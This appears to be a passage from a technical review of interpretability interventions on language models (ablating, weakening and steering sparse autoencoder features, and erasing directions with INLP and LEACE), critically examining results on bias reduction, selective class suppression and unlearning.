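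All the ablations used 100 features per layer because, in most layers, the top 100 account for 75 to 85% of the total attribution, and the next 100 typically add only 5 to 10 percentage points. Attribution is much more spread out in layer 0, where the top 100 account for only about 30%. These figures are running sums of attribution scores. Since the experiment tested only one ablation size, it doesn't show how steep the ablation curve is.

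#### Race and gender

The table shows how well the model still recognised names after each ablation, and how much the bias in its occupation labels changed. Before any ablation, the model's accuracy was 94.9% for race and 87.3% for gender.

| Task used to choose the features | Ranking | Accuracy on names | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | −34.2% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | +23.6% |
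| Race of names | Features on both lists | 95.1% | +96.0% |
| Race of occupations | Attribution | 94.3% | −23.1% |
| Race of occupations | Correlation | 81.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | −6.1% |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5% | −4.4% |
| Gender of occupations | Attribution | 87.3% | −3.5% |
| Gender of occupations | Correlation | 87.6% | +0.6% |

The best result is in the first row, where removing the features cut racial bias by a third, lowered accuracy on names by two points and raised perplexity by only 3.4%. Removing features whose activity correlates with race increased the bias, and removing the features on both lists nearly doubled it. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and the recognition of demographic groups rely on separate mechanisms, and that researchers should target features that predict the biased behaviour instead of every feature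 that encodes race.

The reductions for gender are too small to support this conclusion. Each occupation appears eight times in each task. With base-2 logarithms, an occupation that gets the same gender all eight times has a bias of 1, and changing one label lowers it by 0.54. Shan and Mueller report exactly this drop for "CEO" and "supervisor" after the first gender ablation. The drop for "cook", 0.59, matches one changed label out of seven. Averaged over 41 occupations, these three drops come to 0.041, nearly the whole reduction of 0.042. The 6.1% improvement may therefore come from about three labels out of 328.

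A separate test gives better evidence for gender. It uses 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the right answer goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Removing the attribution features raised accuracy on these 240 sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, or about 24 more correct answers, and overall accuracy rose too. But removing features chosen in the other three ways raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to between 78.3% and 78.9%, so how the features were chosen hardly mattered. Shan and Mueller didn't compare these sets with random features, whose removal might also have raised accuracy.

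#### Education

For education, removing the attribution features increased bias by 75.5%, while removing the correlation features reduced it by 30.7%. The model originally assigned teachers a bachelor's degree in 75% of cases and a master's in the rest, but without the attribution features it assigned them a bachelor's every time. Counselors went from mostly master's degrees to 86% bachelor's degrees. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, because the model falls back on the most common label. The ablation seems to have removed the model's information about the occupations.

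The improvement with correlation features is also doubtful. It came from spreading the labels more evenly. For lawyers, the labels changed from all doctoral to 29% bachelor's, 29% master's and 43% doctoral. American lawyers normally need a professional degree at the doctoral level, so most of these labels are now wrong. A lower average bias can therefore hide new errors in particular occupations.

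#### Effects on the other tasks

The ablations also changed biases that they weren't meant to change, so the feature sets are not specific to one kind of bias. Removing the attribution features for the gender of occupations reduced gender bias by 3.5% but raised education bias by 34%. Removing the attribution features for education reduced gender bias by about 10%, more than removing either set of gender features did.

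Five of the features with the highest attribution for names respond to dates and numbers, scientific writing or computer code. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. A simpler explanation is that some of these features help the model produce a list in the required format. This would also explain why removing the attribution features for the gender of occupations raised perplexity by 70.5%.

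When the prompt asked for the label before the item instead of after it, all the race ablations increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. So even the study's most selective result holds for only one prompt format.

### Weakening features instead of zeroing them

When the important features also serve other purposes, a researcher can weaken them only where they probably signal the concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods with setting the features to zero in Gemma-2-2B. It uses five labelled datasets, including one of news articles on world affairs, sports, business and science. The researchers wanted the model to fail on one class without affecting its performance on the others.

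This is needed because classes share some of the features that they would otherwise zero. For each class, they listed the 80 features with the highest average strength. In a dataset of nouns, verbs and two other parts of speech, about 18% of the listed features were common to all four classes, even with an SAE. Zeroing the features for verbs would therefore also remove many that the model uses for nouns.

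Their own method, APP, estimates how likely it is that a given strength x comes from the target class c:

π(x) = p(x | c) / Σ p(x | cₘ), summed over all classes cₘ

x′ = (1 − π(x)) x

Suppose a feature has strength 50, and this strength is three times as likely in a sports article as in each of the other three kinds. Then π is 3/6, and the method halves the strength. If this strength occurs only in sports articles, π is 1 and the method removes it. The method doesn't change strengths far outside the usual range for the target class.

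The table gives results for an SAE with about 65,000 features. The first number in each cell is the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes, so higher is better. The second is the increase in perplexity.

| Dataset | Zeroing | Zeroing only within the class's usual range | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.60 / 4.76 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.23 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.38 / 3.05 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.16 |
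| Topics of encyclopedia entries | 0.28 / 3.89 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.11 |
| Emotions | 0.12 / 5.46 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.08 |
| Parts of speech | 0 / 1.71 | 0.05 / 0.74 | 0.30 / 0.34 |

For news topics, all three methods look equally selective by accuracy, but zeroing raised perplexity about 20 times as much as APP did. The first two methods are the most directly comparable, because both act on the most active features. APP adjusts every feature in the layer, so its advantage may come partly from using more features. The score of 0 for parts of speech shows the problem with using differences, because the score would be 0 whether every class lost the same accuracy or none lost any.

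The benefit of an SAE also depended on the intervention method. Intervening on SAE features gave better selectivity than intervening on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP, but in only 19 of 40 with zeroing. If this holds more widely, an off-target curve based on zeroing overestimates the side effects of an intervention. Fereidouni and colleagues also found that the partial methods were more selective in models and SAEs whose features have clearly different strengths for different classes (a correlation of 0.77). Researchers can measure this separation before intervening, but some of the correlation may reflect general differences between SAEs and neurons.

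Weakening features in this way requires labelled examples of the target class and of everything that should be preserved. It protects performance on the other classes in the dataset and, as far as perplexity measures it, on ordinary text, but a researcher would still have to test other abilities separately.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Researchers have also tried to use SAE features for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using two small Gemma models and the biology questions from a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Intervening on a single biology feature could make a model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Intervening on several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were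 at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

Zeroing the features was ineffective, however, so Farrell and colleagues had to set them to negative values. An ablation curve for these features would have been nearly flat, even though intervening on one of them could change the answers. Other features may carry the same knowledge, and the negative value may outweigh them. Alternatively, the negative value may disrupt the model's answers to biology questions without removing the knowledge, in which case "unlearning" is too strong a word.

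*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for fixing features at chosen values only when some condition holds, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also intervenes while the model is running. A condition can preserve the model's performance on other subjects, because the intervention stays off there. It helps less with harmless questions about the same subject, which may activate the same features, so an off-target curve for biology should include ordinary biology questions.

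### Steering as a test of a feature's role

Some researchers prefer steering when they want to know what a feature does, partly because zeroing the feature can fail to change the model's behaviour. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character, the personas users assign to it and the characters in its stories. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already knew was linked to it.

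Ablating a feature may not remove a behaviour, because splitting or redundancy may leave the same information in other features. The model can also use the same information from more than one token, so a behaviour that the researcher removes at one position can come back from another. Steering avoids both problems because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several.

The researchers added each feature's direction to the activation at every token, at plus or minus twice the feature's peak strength, and looked for consistent changes in 72 generated texts. Using both signs can reveal effects that ablation would miss. For example, subtracting some features that make the text more literary brought back the assistant's manner of speaking.

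But strong steering can make even random directions look meaningful. Danilov and colleagues applied the same test to 50 random directions in each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed. Most of those that passed had effects that fitted no clear category, and none made a persona behave like the assistant, whereas some of the selected features did. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the kind of effect matters more.

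The objections to ablation apply mainly to removing one feature at a time. To produce an ablation curve, a researcher removes many features together and can do so at every token. Removing them together deals with splitting and redundancy as long as the ranking includes the other features that carry the concept. Ablation is also a more relevant test than steering for planning a removal, since strong steering can exaggerate a feature's normal role.

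### Removing directions

When an SAE divides one direction among many features, the researcher can remove the direction itself. For j perpendicular directions u₁ to uⱼ, each of length 1, this means

h′ = h − Σ (uᵢ · h) uᵢ

Removing one direction, then two, then five gives an ablation curve plotted against the number of directions. This curve can be steep even when the curve over features is flat.

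One useful, established method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until new classifiers do no better than chance. Another is amnesic probing, which uses INLP to remove a property such as part of speech and then measures how much worse the model predicts words. It compares this damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, a control similar to the random sets for SAE features.

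LEACE calculates the required change directly instead of training a series of classifiers. It makes the average activation the same with and without the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear classifier can then do better than giving the same answer every time. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE has to remove only one direction. INLP may remove many directions for the same concept, because removing each classifier's direction leaves some of the information behind. The length of an INLP curve therefore depends on the method as well as the concept.

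Making a concept unreadable to linear classifiers doesn't guarantee that the model stops using it, because later layers aren't linear. The direction chosen for removal may also be the wrong one. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on deceptive answers, removing the whole direction of their truth probe flipped fewer answers than removing 54 well-chosen features did.

Marks and colleagues point out that erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE also need labeled data in which the unwanted signal and the intended one do not always occur together. In the biased biographies, the direction that separates professors from nurses mixes gender and profession, so removing it damages both. SHIFT avoids this problem because a person can judge the features individually.

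#### One axis built from many features

SAE features can also help find the direction. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They chose the features whose activity differed most between photographs of men and women, combined their encoder weights into one axis and removed that axis from the image's activation. They then measured gender bias in the retrieved images and how well the model classified hair colour. The last column gives the worst group's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

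| Intervention | Gender bias | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zeroing the features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Removing one axis | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Removing an adjusted axis | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Removing one axis reduced bias more than zeroing the features and did less damage. Part of the damage from zeroing may come from the SAE itself, because the image's activation seems to have been replaced with an SAE reconstruction that leaves out the error. The adjusted axis, designed to protect the classification, almost eliminated the damage but reduced bias by only 30%, compared with 69% for the original axis. Removing a single direction therefore doesn't guarantee that other abilities are left intact.

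These results also don't mean that one kind of intervention is better in general. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that, for safety behaviour, the apparent advantage of sparse over dense interventions depends on how researchers match the baseline.

### When the curve is flat in every basis

A concept may also resist removal by neurons, by SAE features and by directions. One possible reason is that it depends on a combination of signals. Suppose two signals can each be +1 or −1, and the concept is present when they differ:

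| Concept | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Present | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Consider a concept that is present when two binary signals differ, with all four combinations of the signals equally common. The average activation is the same with and without the concept, so LEACE finds nothing to remove and a trained linear classifier does no better than chance. A later nonlinear layer can still detect the concept by checking whether the signals differ. Removing either signal would destroy the concept, but it would also damage everything else that uses that signal. A wide SAE might learn a separate feature for each combination, and removing the two that stand for the concept would be more selective. An ablation curve that is flat or shows damage to other behavior in one set of units can therefore look different in another.

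Self-repair is another possible reason. If later layers can rebuild the answer from earlier tokens, removing the concept at one layer will have little effect in any basis. Before giving up, a researcher should try removing it at several layers and at every token, and plot an off-target curve for each attempt.

If this fails as well, fine-tuning may be the better choice, since it can change many weights at once without anyone having to list the features involved. Farrell and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SAEs or the interventions based on them would have to improve to match existing fine-tuning methods for unlearning. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, so it needs the same comparison. The researcher can save the model at several points during training and plot the loss of the concept and the off-target loss against the number of training steps.
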